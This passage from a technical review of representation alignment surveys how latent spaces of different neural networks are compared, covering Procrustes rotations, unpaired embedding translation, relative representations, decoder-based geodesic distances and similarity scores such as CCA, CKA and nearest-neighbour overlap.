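Shared initialisation could explain the high cosines. If all the autoencoders started from the same random columns and training moved those columns only slightly, the columns would still match, whatever the models had learned. McCann does not say how the autoencoders were initialised. Training a second autoencoder from the same starting columns on a randomly rotated copy of one model's latents would test this. High cosines between the two autoencoders' columns would show that the match comes from the initialisation.

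Two networks can also differ by more than a rotation of the residual stream. If that were the only difference, a matching rotation would align their weights as well. McCann searched for one in the small transformers with shared input and output weights, allowing for the network's other symmetries, but the largest error for any weight matrix was still at least 0.26, compared with a target of 0.001. The seeds behaved almost identically but worked differently internally, and predictions from one seed of how much each component matters correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with measurements in the others.

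### Moving steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's latents to change its behaviour. McCann built three for the small transformer and applied them unchanged to models trained from other seeds, which again shared its input and output weights. One had nearly the same effect as in the original, one needed about four times the strength, and one did more damage than in the original. In Pythia-70m, where the seeds shared no weights, all three vectors tested changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's.

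The Pythia measurement doesn't show that these transfers are "inverted", as McCann calls them, because KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. An arbitrary vector could disrupt a model just as much. McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model, but tested the vectors only without rotation. Sweeney's experiment on the ten negative-sign coordinates is a reason for caution about this recommendation, because the effects on the outputs correlated at only 0.209 when a full rotation carried the interventions from one Qwen generation to the next.

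### Choosing the frame before training

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models trained from different seeds use unrelated frames. Oskin aligned two 12-layer, 125-million-parameter language models from different seeds by their read-outs, which matched with an R² of 0.81, and compared the directions that represented a set of concepts in each layer. The two models' directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for randomly oriented frames and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements within one model.

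If the two models differed only by a rotation of the whole residual stream, aligning the read-outs would have aligned the concepts too. Oskin uses the term "free gauge" loosely for the choice of frame, because the two models compute different functions even though they perform about equally well.

Oskin also showed that a frame can be chosen in advance. Each run began by drawing a random orthogonal basis, and training penalised correlations between the latents' coordinates in that basis for the first six layers. The models also had a fixed rotation halfway through and a penalty that kept the early layers perpendicular to the read-out. Seven of eight seeds trained successfully. Their remaining correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker in the chosen basis than in the comparison bases, and perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

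Penalising the correlated share of the total variance would let a model lower the penalty by making one direction large enough to dominate all the others. Oskin prevented this by scaling every coordinate to the same size before applying the penalty.

Oskin suggests that models trained in a shared basis could be compared without alignment, but did not test this, because each run used a different basis. The penalty also allows the axes to be reordered or their signs flipped, since neither changes how strongly the axes are correlated. Two models could therefore use the same axis for different information. At best, a shared basis would reduce alignment to matching coordinates.

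### Aligning without paired data

All the methods so far need both models' latents for the same inputs. Without these pairs, we have two clouds of points and don't know which points correspond. If both clouds were isotropic Gaussians, we couldn't recover the map, since every rotation would fit equally well. Real embeddings form irregular clouds, and their shape can reveal the map.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, a method that translates text embeddings between models in this way. It trains small neural networks to convert each model's embeddings to a shared latent space and back. Four requirements guide the training:

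- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail.
- An embedding that passes through the shared space and back to its own model should be unchanged.
- An embedding translated to the other model and back should be unchanged.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between embeddings.

The researchers trained each translator on a million text passages per model, with no overlap between the two models' passages, and tested it on new ones. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings came from the same text. For pairs of models built on different pretrained networks, this top-1 accuracy was 0.82 to 1.00. Pairs built on the same pretrained network are a much weaker test, because their untranslated embeddings already scored 0.99 or 1.00.

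The method was less reliable on unfamiliar data. On medical records, accuracy for translations between different pretrained networks fell to between 0.01 and 0.60. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.72. Accuracy also depended on the amount of data. In one test with a million embeddings from the target model, it was 0.92 with a million from the source model, 0.81 with 50,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

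Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs. In a separate test of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time. Someone without paired data would need another way to recognise the good runs.

Vec2vec was partly motivated by a security risk. Someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them into the embedding space of a known model, then use existing tools to recover the text. In a test on 50 company emails, a language model judged that the recovered text leaked information about up to 80% of them, depending on the pair of models.

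Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the neural networks with a nearly orthogonal linear map. The method first centres the embeddings and scales them to length 1, and then has three stages:

1. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, and match the clusters of the two models so that the similarities between clusters agree as well as possible. Repeat this 30 times with different clusterings.
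2. Describe every embedding by its similarity to each matched cluster. Pair it with the average of the 50 embeddings in the other model that have the closest descriptions, and fit a Procrustes rotation to these approximate pairs.
3. Rotate the embeddings, find new neighbours, and fit again. Repeat this many times, and finish with one correction based on 500 smaller clusters.

Averaging successive rotations makes the final map only approximately orthogonal. With 60,000 sentences, including 8,192 for testing, top-1 accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 for every pair of models. One run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. For one pair of models, accuracy sometimes dropped to about 0.90, and using 30 clusters made this rarer. Dar drew the sentences for both models from the same collection, so the results don't show how well the method works when the two sets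 of texts differ in content.

The embedding spaces are less alike than these accuracies suggest. After Dar's alignment, the average cosine between a translated embedding and its correct target was only 0.49 to 0.71. Unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1, so 0.5 is enough to pick out the right text among thousands. Jha and colleagues report higher cosines, from 0.74 to 0.92, but they did not subtract the average embedding, which Dar estimates at 30% to 70% of a vector's length. In one of their comparisons, vec2vec and a baseline method had similar cosines, 0.87 and 0.85, but their accuracies were 0.95 and 0.00.

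### How flexible the map may be

A more flexible map always fits the training pairs at least as well, but if the map is unrestricted, a good fit is no evidence that the two latent spaces are related. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can send any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size, in any pairing. An unrestricted map could therefore fit the training pairs perfectly even if the two networks' latents were paired at random.

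In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about maps between a network and an algorithm it may implement. Suppose a language model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". One possible algorithm checks whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA and chooses a name accordingly. To test whether the network does this, researchers train an invertible map that converts its latents to new coordinates, some of which are meant to hold the pattern. They replace those coordinates with the values from another sentence, convert back, and run the rest of the network. The score is how often the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

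According to the theorem, an unrestricted map can give any algorithm for the task a perfect score on any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer gives different inputs different latents;
- at every layer, each possible output results from some latent;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

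These assumptions are mild for language models. Since every latent identifies its input, the map can act as a huge lookup table that puts the required values in the required places. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a map.

In the experiments, when the map was a flexible neural network, untrained Pythia models of every tested size, from 31 to 410 million parameters, reached near-perfect scores on the name task. The theorem does not cover these models, because an untrained network cannot solve the task. The high scores apparently came from the map. With orthogonal maps, only the fully trained 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score.

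The flexible maps passed an ordinary held-out test on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the sentences contained names that were not in the training data. A held-out set therefore needs to differ from the training data in the way that matters to the claim.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is reason to believe the network represents the relevant features linearly. They find it suggestive that the scores of linear maps followed the network's performance during training, but say they cannot formally justify drawing a conclusion from this. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the maps may also have learned part of the task.

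The argument for fitting only a linear or orthogonal map is stronger when comparing two networks, because theory predicts that equivalent networks differ by such a map. If only a nonlinear map aligns two networks, their representations may contain the same information, but they differ by more than a linear map.

Even a rotation can align two untrained networks, because they often give similar latents to similar inputs. Fitting the same class of maps to untrained copies, and to trained networks with shuffled pairs, shows how much agreement to expect without shared learning. Only agreement above that level is evidence that training led the two networks to similar representations.

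## Descriptions of a latent space that do not depend on its coordinates

We can compare two latent spaces without fitting a map between them by describing each space with quantities that the permitted maps cannot change. Angles are enough if the maps are orthogonal, but a useful description that stays the same under every smooth map has to use the decoder as well as the latents. Invariance alone is not enough. Syrota and colleagues remark in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* that a distance that is 0 between identical latents and 1 between all others stays the same under every invertible map, but gives little information about which inputs are similar.

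### Cosines to shared anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, choose a set of inputs called anchors and replace every latent z by its cosine similarities to the anchors' latents:

r(z) = (cos(z, a₁), …, cos(z, aₘ)).

This list is the relative representation of the input. Two models with the same anchors produce lists of the same length, even if their latent spaces have different dimensions, and each entry refers to the same anchor in both.

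Suppose an input has the latent (3, 4) and two anchors have the latents (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input's relative representation, which lists its cosine similarity to each anchor, is (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn changes the three latents to (−4, 3), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling every vector also leaves them unchanged. But multiplying only the first coordinate by 4/3 changes the input's latent to (4, 4) while the anchors keep their directions, so both cosines become 0.71. Shifts change the cosines too, so the latents need centring first.

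The cosines between z and the anchors do not depend on the length of z. They are a linear function of the unit vector z/‖z‖, so they determine the direction of z if the anchors span the latent space. With fewer anchors than dimensions, different directions can have the same cosines.

The anchors are paired inputs, like those Procrustes alignment needs, but there is no map to fit. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, points out that this requires one description per model, whereas aligning every pair of models requires one map per pair. Aligning all the models to a single reference would save about as much work.

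### Joining an encoder to another run's decoder

Moschella and colleagues used relative representations to combine an encoder from one training run with a decoder from another, without further training. The decoder must have been trained on relative representations. When they swapped encoders between ordinary autoencoders trained from different seeds, the average reconstruction error on four image data sets rose from 0.0016 to 0.1006. Autoencoders with relative representations had a higher error before the swap, 0.0028, but it rose only to 0.0082.

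They also joined networks trained on different languages, using translated reviews as anchors. A sentiment classifier trained on an English encoder had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) of 90 with that encoder, 83 with a Spanish one and 66 with a Japanese one. On ImageNet, classifiers scored 73 to 82 with their own image encoder and 31 to 62 with another. On a smaller image set, scores dropped most for classifiers trained on the only encoder with more latent dimensions than anchors, which suggests that using too few anchors loses useful information.

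All of this assumes that training runs differ by maps that preserve angles, but equal predictions generally guarantee only that the representations are related by an invertible linear map, which need not preserve angles. Maiorca, who helped develop the method, acknowledges in his thesis that no theorem predicts which pairs of models will be similar enough for it to work. He also reports that no single class of maps gave the best match, as measured by a similarity score called centred kernel alignment, for all the pretrained image encoders tested. Combining relative representations based on different distances often helps, but it can do worse than using a single distance when the models have different architectures.

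### Learned anchors and whitened inner products

*Relative Representations* (2024) proposes a normalised version that stays the same when the coordinates are reordered or scaled unequally, but not under general rotations. It leaves open how to make a version that stays the same under both rotations and unequal scaling, and therefore under every invertible linear map.

The similarity measure in Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, has this property in its exact form:

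s(z, a) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the mean of the model's latents and Σ their covariance matrix. If an affine map turns each latent z into Az + c, the two differences are multiplied by A, and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. Its inverse is A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹, so every A cancels. In the example above, suppose the latents have mean 0 and the identity as covariance. The product of (3, 4) with the first anchor is 3. After we stretch the first coordinate by 4/3, the variance along it is 16/9, and the product is 4 × (4/3) ÷ (16/9), which is again 3.

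Svendsen and colleagues blend the measured covariance with 15% of a covariance with equal variance in every direction, to avoid dividing by very small variances. They describe the resulting loss of invariance as slight, but it can be large when the stretching is extreme. If two coordinates have variance 1 and we stretch the first tenfold, the blended variances are 92.6 and 8.4 instead of 100 and 1. The second coordinate then contributes about an eighth as much as before.

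They also replace random anchors with learned ones. Each anchor is a weighted average of the latents of many paired inputs, with the same weights in every model. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so applying an affine map to the latents applies the same map to the anchors. They train the weights to spread the anchors over the data and, in the version tested below, to give the same input similar descriptions in several models. They leave the test model out of this training.

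| Test between different models | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened product |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four encoders (F1) | 53–82 | 78–92 |
| Review sentiment, five languages (F1) | 67–81 | 86–92 |
| Finding the same sentence, four language models (% ranked first) | 0.3–10 | 82–96 |

In the two classification tests, these scores were at most 3.4 points below those of classifiers trained directly on the test encoder's latents. The sentence test is narrower, because all 3,300 sentences came from templates. Both changes are necessary, since the whitened product with random anchors often gave lower accuracy than the original method.

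Class labels transferred better than the identity of individual images. Between two vision transformers, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.40 with the new method and 0.02 with the old one. This score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so a perfect score is 1.

Svendsen and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 paired inputs per latent dimension to reach nearly the best accuracy on images. That many pairs is also enough to fit a linear map between the models directly, but they compared their method only with random anchors and cosines, so it is unclear whether learned anchors have any advantage over ordinary alignment in this setting. *ReLATE* (2026) uses paired images and texts to learn the anchors as free vectors in each latent space. These anchors no longer represent particular inputs, so the method is closer to fitting a map for each space.

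### Lengths measured through the decoder

A nonlinear reparameterisation does not preserve cosines or whitened products, but it does preserve distances measured by how much the output changes along a path through the latent space.

Let g be the decoder and J(z) the matrix of its partial derivatives at z. A small step v from z changes the output by approximately Jv, whose squared length is vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric, because it brings lengths from the output space back to the latent space. A latent curve γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, has the length

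L(γ) = ∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ γ′(t)) dt,

with J taken at γ(t). This is the ordinary length of the decoded curve g(γ(t)). If a reparameterisation h replaces z by h(z), the decoder becomes g∘h⁻¹ and the curve becomes h∘γ. The decoded curve is the same as before, so its length is too.

For example, suppose a model has one latent and its decoder outputs two pixel values, g(z) = (3z, 4z). The latents 1 and 2 are 1 apart, and the decoded line between them has length 5. Under the map w = z³, the latents become 1 and 8, which are 7 apart. The new decoder is (3w^(1/3), 4w^(1/3)), for which JᵀJ = (25/9)w^(−4/3). The decoded length is therefore

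∫₁⁸ (5/3) w^(−2/3) dw = 5(8^(1/3) − 1) = 5.

With more than one latent, many curves connect two points. The shortest is called a geodesic, and its length is the geodesic distance. This distance usually differs from the direct distance between the two outputs. For example, once the discs in two images no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not increase the pixel difference between the images, but it does lengthen the path of images that moves one disc to the other's position. If the discs have slightly blurred edges and stay within the frame, the geodesic distance is proportional to the distance between their centres, whether the latents are horizontal and vertical position or distance and angle from the corner.

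### Why equivalent models agree on these distances

Syrota and colleagues prove that geodesic distances are identifiable in generative models under four conditions:

- The latent space is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The decoder, which must be smooth, gives different outputs for different latents.
- J has full column rank, so every small latent step changes the output to first order.
- All the decoders that the model allows produce the same set of outputs.

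Xi and Bloem-Reddy's map between the latent spaces of two such models applies one decoder and then the inverse of the other. If the models assign the same distribution to the data, this map preserves the pullback metric by the chain rule. The two models therefore agree on geodesic distances, and on angles, areas, volumes and curvature measured with that metric. The result requires no labels and no change to training, but it leaves the coordinates undetermined, so it cannot be used to identify which latent follows a disc's size.

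Even when distances are identifiable, some statistics have more than one valid value. For example, the average of data in a curved space can be defined as the point with the smallest mean squared distance to the data. Two opposite points on a circle have two such averages if distance is measured along the circle.

Syrota and colleagues also show that ordinary Euclidean distances between latents can be identifiable only if the decoded surface is flat, in the sense that a rolled-up sheet of paper is still flat. The images of a moving disc of fixed size form a flat surface. If the disc also varies in size, the surface is curved, because moving a large disc changes more pixels than moving a small one.

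*Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) instead trains the decoder so that Euclidean distances approximate geodesic ones. This makes distances easy to compute, but it restricts the decoder to nearly flat surfaces, which may not fit the data.

### Variation across thirty training runs

To test whether geodesic distances are more reproducible in practice, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different seeds on each of two data sets. In every model, they measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean, which makes distances in different units comparable.

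The first set of models had two latent dimensions and was trained on three classes of handwritten digits, with a decoder designed to satisfy all four conditions. The second set were ordinary VAEs with 64 latent dimensions, trained on photographs of faces. Their decoders might map different latent points to the same image, but J had full rank when checked. In both experiments, geodesic distances varied less between seeds than Euclidean distances did.

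The t-statistics for the difference were −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. The reported p-values were 1.00 because the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, which is the direction of the observed difference. A test in the other direction would give very small p-values, but these would overstate the evidence somewhat because the 100 pairs all come from the same 30 models and are not independent.

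The geodesic calculation averaged over an ensemble of eight decoders, which may explain part of the improvement by removing some of the variation between seeds. A stable distance is also not necessarily informative, since the pixel difference between two test images does not vary between models at all. Comparing the geodesic distance with this pixel difference would help to show what the latent space adds.

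### The cost of finding shortest paths

Computing a Euclidean distance takes one formula, but computing a geodesic distance requires searching over curves. Syrota and colleagues represent each curve as a spline, a chain of cubic polynomials, and adjust it step by step to minimise its energy, which is half the integral of its squared speed. They have to repeat this search for every pair of points.

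The shortest path may also cross a region with no training data, where the decoder's outputs are arbitrary. The ensemble makes such shortcuts less likely, because its decoders tend to disagree there and their disagreement adds to the energy. But *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) tested a related method, in which the decoder's variance is large away from the data, and found that the path still left the region containing data and the optimisation did not converge.

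In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) avoid searching for the geodesic by drawing a straight line between two latents and measuring the length of the curve it decodes to. This length is never less than the geodesic distance. For 100 images from each of two data sets, ranking the pairs by the energies of the straight lines gave almost the same order as ranking them by the energies of the true geodesics, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 1.00.

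However, the shortcut loses the invariance that motivated the method. A given curve has the same decoded length in all coordinates, but a nonlinear map turns straight lines into curved ones, so the shortcut measures different curves in different latent spaces. Suppose a disc lies 50 pixels from the corner in two images, at an angle of 10 degrees in one and 80 degrees in the other. If the latents are horizontal and vertical position, the straight line between the two latent points moves the disc 57 pixels. If the latents are distance and angle, the straight line moves the disc 61 pixels along an arc around the corner. The shortcut is exactly invariant only to affine maps, although it works well wherever straight lines are close to geodesics.

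### Choosing a metric for the outputs

The geodesic distance also depends on how we measure differences between outputs. Giving one colour channel twice the weight of the others would change the distances between images, and possibly which images are nearest neighbours. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, and that an explicit choice is more transparent than an arbitrary latent distance. This argument is more convincing for physical measurements than for pixels.

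Experiments by Yu and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They described each image by its decoder-based distances to a set of anchors, which combines the pullback metric with relative representations. They trained a small network on top of each pretrained image encoder, since these encoders have no decoder. In one version, the network classified images, and they measured distances between its class scores. In the other, it learned to recognise individual training images, and they measured distances in its last hidden layer. The table gives averages over pairs of encoders.

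| Description | Same image, CIFAR-10 | Same image, ImageNet | Class accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Class accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Distances from class scores | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Distances from image recognition | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

The first two columns give the mean reciprocal rank for finding the same image in another model. The last two give the accuracy of a classifier trained on one encoder and applied to another. On CIFAR-10, the metric based on class scores was the best for transferring a classifier but the worst for finding individual images, since it is insensitive to most differences within a class. Part of the agreement comes from the added networks, because two accurate classifiers produce similar scores for the same image even if the encoders beneath them have little else in common.

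A language model outputs a probability distribution, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a more natural measure of change than Euclidean distance. *FishBack* (2026) shows that adding a small vector δ to a latent vector changes the prediction by a divergence of approximately ½δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ. J is the Jacobian of the model's final representation with respect to the latent vector, and H is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to that representation. According to *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), reparameterising a hidden layer does not change this geometry if later layers undo the reparameterisation.

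Under this metric, the same latent step can have very different lengths depending on the prediction. For a choice between two tokens, the Fisher information of the log-odds is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. It is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the same small change in the log-odds is about five times as long at p = 0.5. Steps that do not affect the prediction have length zero. In the last layer of the ten-class ResNet-18, such steps span at least 503 of the 512 dimensions, so the full-rank condition fails and many different latents are at distance zero from each other.

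### When two models decode different surfaces

Syrota and colleagues' theorem requires both decoders to produce exactly the same set of outputs, which finite training runs do not achieve. Even small differences can matter, because lengths depend on the decoder's derivatives. Suppose one decoder outputs (z, 0) and another outputs (z, ε sin(z/ε)) for some small ε. Their outputs never differ by more than ε, so the two models have almost the same reconstruction error when ε is small. But the curve traced by the second decoder is about 22% longer over any long stretch, however small ε is. Similar reconstructions therefore do not guarantee similar geodesic distances, unless something also keeps the decoders smooth.

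A comparison can also use weaker information than exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests the conjecture that different models approach a common representation as they improve. It finds that models agree well on which inputs are close to each other, but agree less as the test requires the distances themselves to match.

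## Similarity scores and what each one ignores

Two latent spaces can agree in one respect and differ in another, so a similarity score means little unless we know which differences it ignores. Klabunde and colleagues say that a score should stay the same under the maps we consider harmless and change under all others. Which maps are harmless depends on what the score is for. Equal predictions determine last-layer latents only up to an invertible linear map, so a score that changes under such maps partly measures an arbitrary choice of coordinates. But anyone who uses distances in the latent space needs a score that changes when the space is stretched.

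### Four scores for a pair of models

As in Procrustes alignment, let A and B hold the centred latents of two models for the same n inputs, with one row per input, and let ‖·‖² be the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts by whitening both sets of latents, which gives Ã = A(AᵀA)^(−1/2) and B̃ = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2). The singular values ρ₁, ρ₂, … of ÃᵀB̃ are the canonical correlations. A common summary is their mean square,

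R²_CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²)/p,

where p is the smaller of the two models' numbers of latents. Whitening undoes any invertible linear map except for a rotation, and rotations do not change singular values, so CCA ignores all invertible linear maps.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks:

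CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖).

We can also calculate the numerator by multiplying each pair of inputs' dot product in one model by their dot product in the other and adding up the results. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two models' n × n tables of dot products. Orthogonal maps don't change CKA because they preserve dot products, and uniform scaling doesn't change it because the scale factor cancels in the ratio. Other linear maps generally do change it.

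The Procrustes distance is the error that remains after the best rotation,

d = √(‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)),

where σ₁, σ₂, … are again the singular values of AᵀB. It ignores orthogonal maps but not scaling. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes a close relative, the Riemannian shape distance, which also ignores uniform scaling.

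Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only the identity of each input's neighbours. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of k inputs nearest to input i in the two models, then

mKNN = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

It ignores rotations, uniform scaling and any other change, even a nonlinear one, that leaves every input with the same k nearest neighbours.

### A canonical correlation of 1 and a CKA of 0.71

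Suppose A holds whitened two-dimensional latents, so its coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, and B is a copy with the second coordinate shrunk tenfold. An invertible linear map relates the two, so both canonical correlations are 1. For CKA we need three diagonal matrices. Apart from a common factor that cancels, AᵀB has diagonal entries 1 and 0.1, AᵀA has 1 and 1, and BᵀB has 1 and 0.01. This gives

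CKA = (1² + 0.1²) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(1² + 0.01²)) = 1.01/1.414 = 0.71.

The shrinking can also change nearest neighbours. An input at (0, 0) is initially closer to one at (0.5, 0) than to one at (0, 2), but the shrinking moves the latter to (0, 0.2), where it is closer.

Both scores are correct because they measure different properties. The canonical correlation of 1 means that every linear read-out of one space has an exact equivalent in the other, while the CKA of 0.71 means that the similarities between inputs differ from one space to the other.

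CKA can also be higher than the mean squared canonical correlation. If two models share one direction with variance 100 but each have ten unrelated directions with variance 1, CKA is 0.999, while the mean squared canonical correlation is 1/11, or about 0.09. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains the difference by writing CKA as a version of CCA that also weights directions by their variance.

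Two networks can have high CKA and still compute different functions. Han's restored language model had a CKA of about 0.99 with the original in every layer but predicted text extremely badly. Training the corrupted model instead to match the original's output probabilities brought its perplexity to within about 1% of the original's, although its latents were no better aligned than before.

### Why CCA needs many inputs

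Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same value for every representation with as many linearly independent latents as inputs. CCA then equals 1 whatever the models have learned. CCA can also be high for mismatched data when there are fewer latents than inputs. If we pair the inputs of two models at random, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is q/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and q is the larger number of latents. For two models with 768 latents each and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.77.

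Kornblith and colleagues also defend CKA's sensitivity to stretching. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different initial weights have similar leading principal components, so the relative size of directions carries information. In their tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks where earlier scores based on CCA failed. A score that ignores both rotations and unequal rescaling of the axes must ignore every invertible linear map, as CCA does, so there is no compromise between CKA and CCA.

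### The claim that large models converge

The choice of score has mattered most in a dispute about whether large models increasingly represent the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

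"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by how much they agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places. Models that performed well on more of 19 other image tasks also agreed more with one another. To compare vision with language, the paper used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, encoding the images with vision models and the captions with language models. It measured how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption, and reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision models.

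The overlap reached only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give 0.01, so the models do agree to some extent, but they are far from sharing a representation. Huh and colleagues chose a measure based on neighbours partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose, since the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

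### Calibration against random pairings

Larger models tend to have more latents and more layers, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that both can raise a score without any real agreement. With independent latents, the expected CKA grows roughly in proportion to the number of latents divided by the number of inputs. Extra layers provide more pairs from which to pick the highest score. Their remedy has four steps:

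1. Calculate the score as usual, including the maximum over layers.
2. Shuffle which caption belongs to which image, using the same shuffle in every layer, and calculate the maximum again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these results exceed.
4. Replace the original score s by (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or by 0 if s is below τ.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) already addressed the bias in CKA, but shuffling works for any score and also accounts for choosing the best layer.

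Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1,024 Wikipedia images with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They then correlated each score with the language models' ability.

| Score | Correlation with ability, original | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the global arrangement of inputs. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found no agreement between models on distances, even among close neighbours.

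Their argument relies on shuffling, which is a good control because it leaves each model's latents unchanged and destroys only the pairing. A score that persists after shuffling therefore cannot be evidence of shared knowledge about particular inputs. But a correlation of 0.45 is not zero, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack evidence for global convergence but have not disproved it.

### Larger sets of images

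Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the surviving agreement is local. Among 1,024 varied images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles. Among millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions that name the same make, so the two sets of neighbours no longer overlap even though both are sensible.

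To test this, they kept the original 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections with near-duplicates removed. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. When they instead let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap was stable.

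An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million pairs, but Koepke and colleagues argue that this shows only partial agreement, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Their best evidence is that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same collections. Two models can therefore agree on close neighbours even among millions of candidates, so the fall in overlap is not simply a side effect of larger collections.

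Scale also affected whether better language models agreed more with DINOv2. Among a million pairs, they no longer did when the comparison used the ten nearest neighbours, but they did when it used the nearest 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that both earlier papers measured agreement on broad categories.

They also checked whether the 2024 trend had continued, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pairs. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than a constant did. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the line still had some predictive value, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49.

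Short captions leave out much of what an image shows, which might explain the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues therefore generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of its level between two vision models, but the rank correlation between their pairwise distances reached only 51% to 58%. Within single classes, the rank correlation reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models. This relative gap is smaller than the one across all images, which fits less easily with the claim that the models differ mainly in fine detail.

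### Ordering the criteria by strength

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that much of the conflict comes from comparing criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. For exact agreement, and leaving ties aside, five criteria run from strongest to weakest:

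1. Both models give the same distances between all inputs.
2. The distances are the same apart from a common scale, which is when CKA equals 1.
3. The models put all pairs of inputs in the same order, from closest to furthest apart.
4. For each input, they rank the other inputs in the same order.
5. For each input, they have the same k nearest neighbours, which is when mKNN equals 1.

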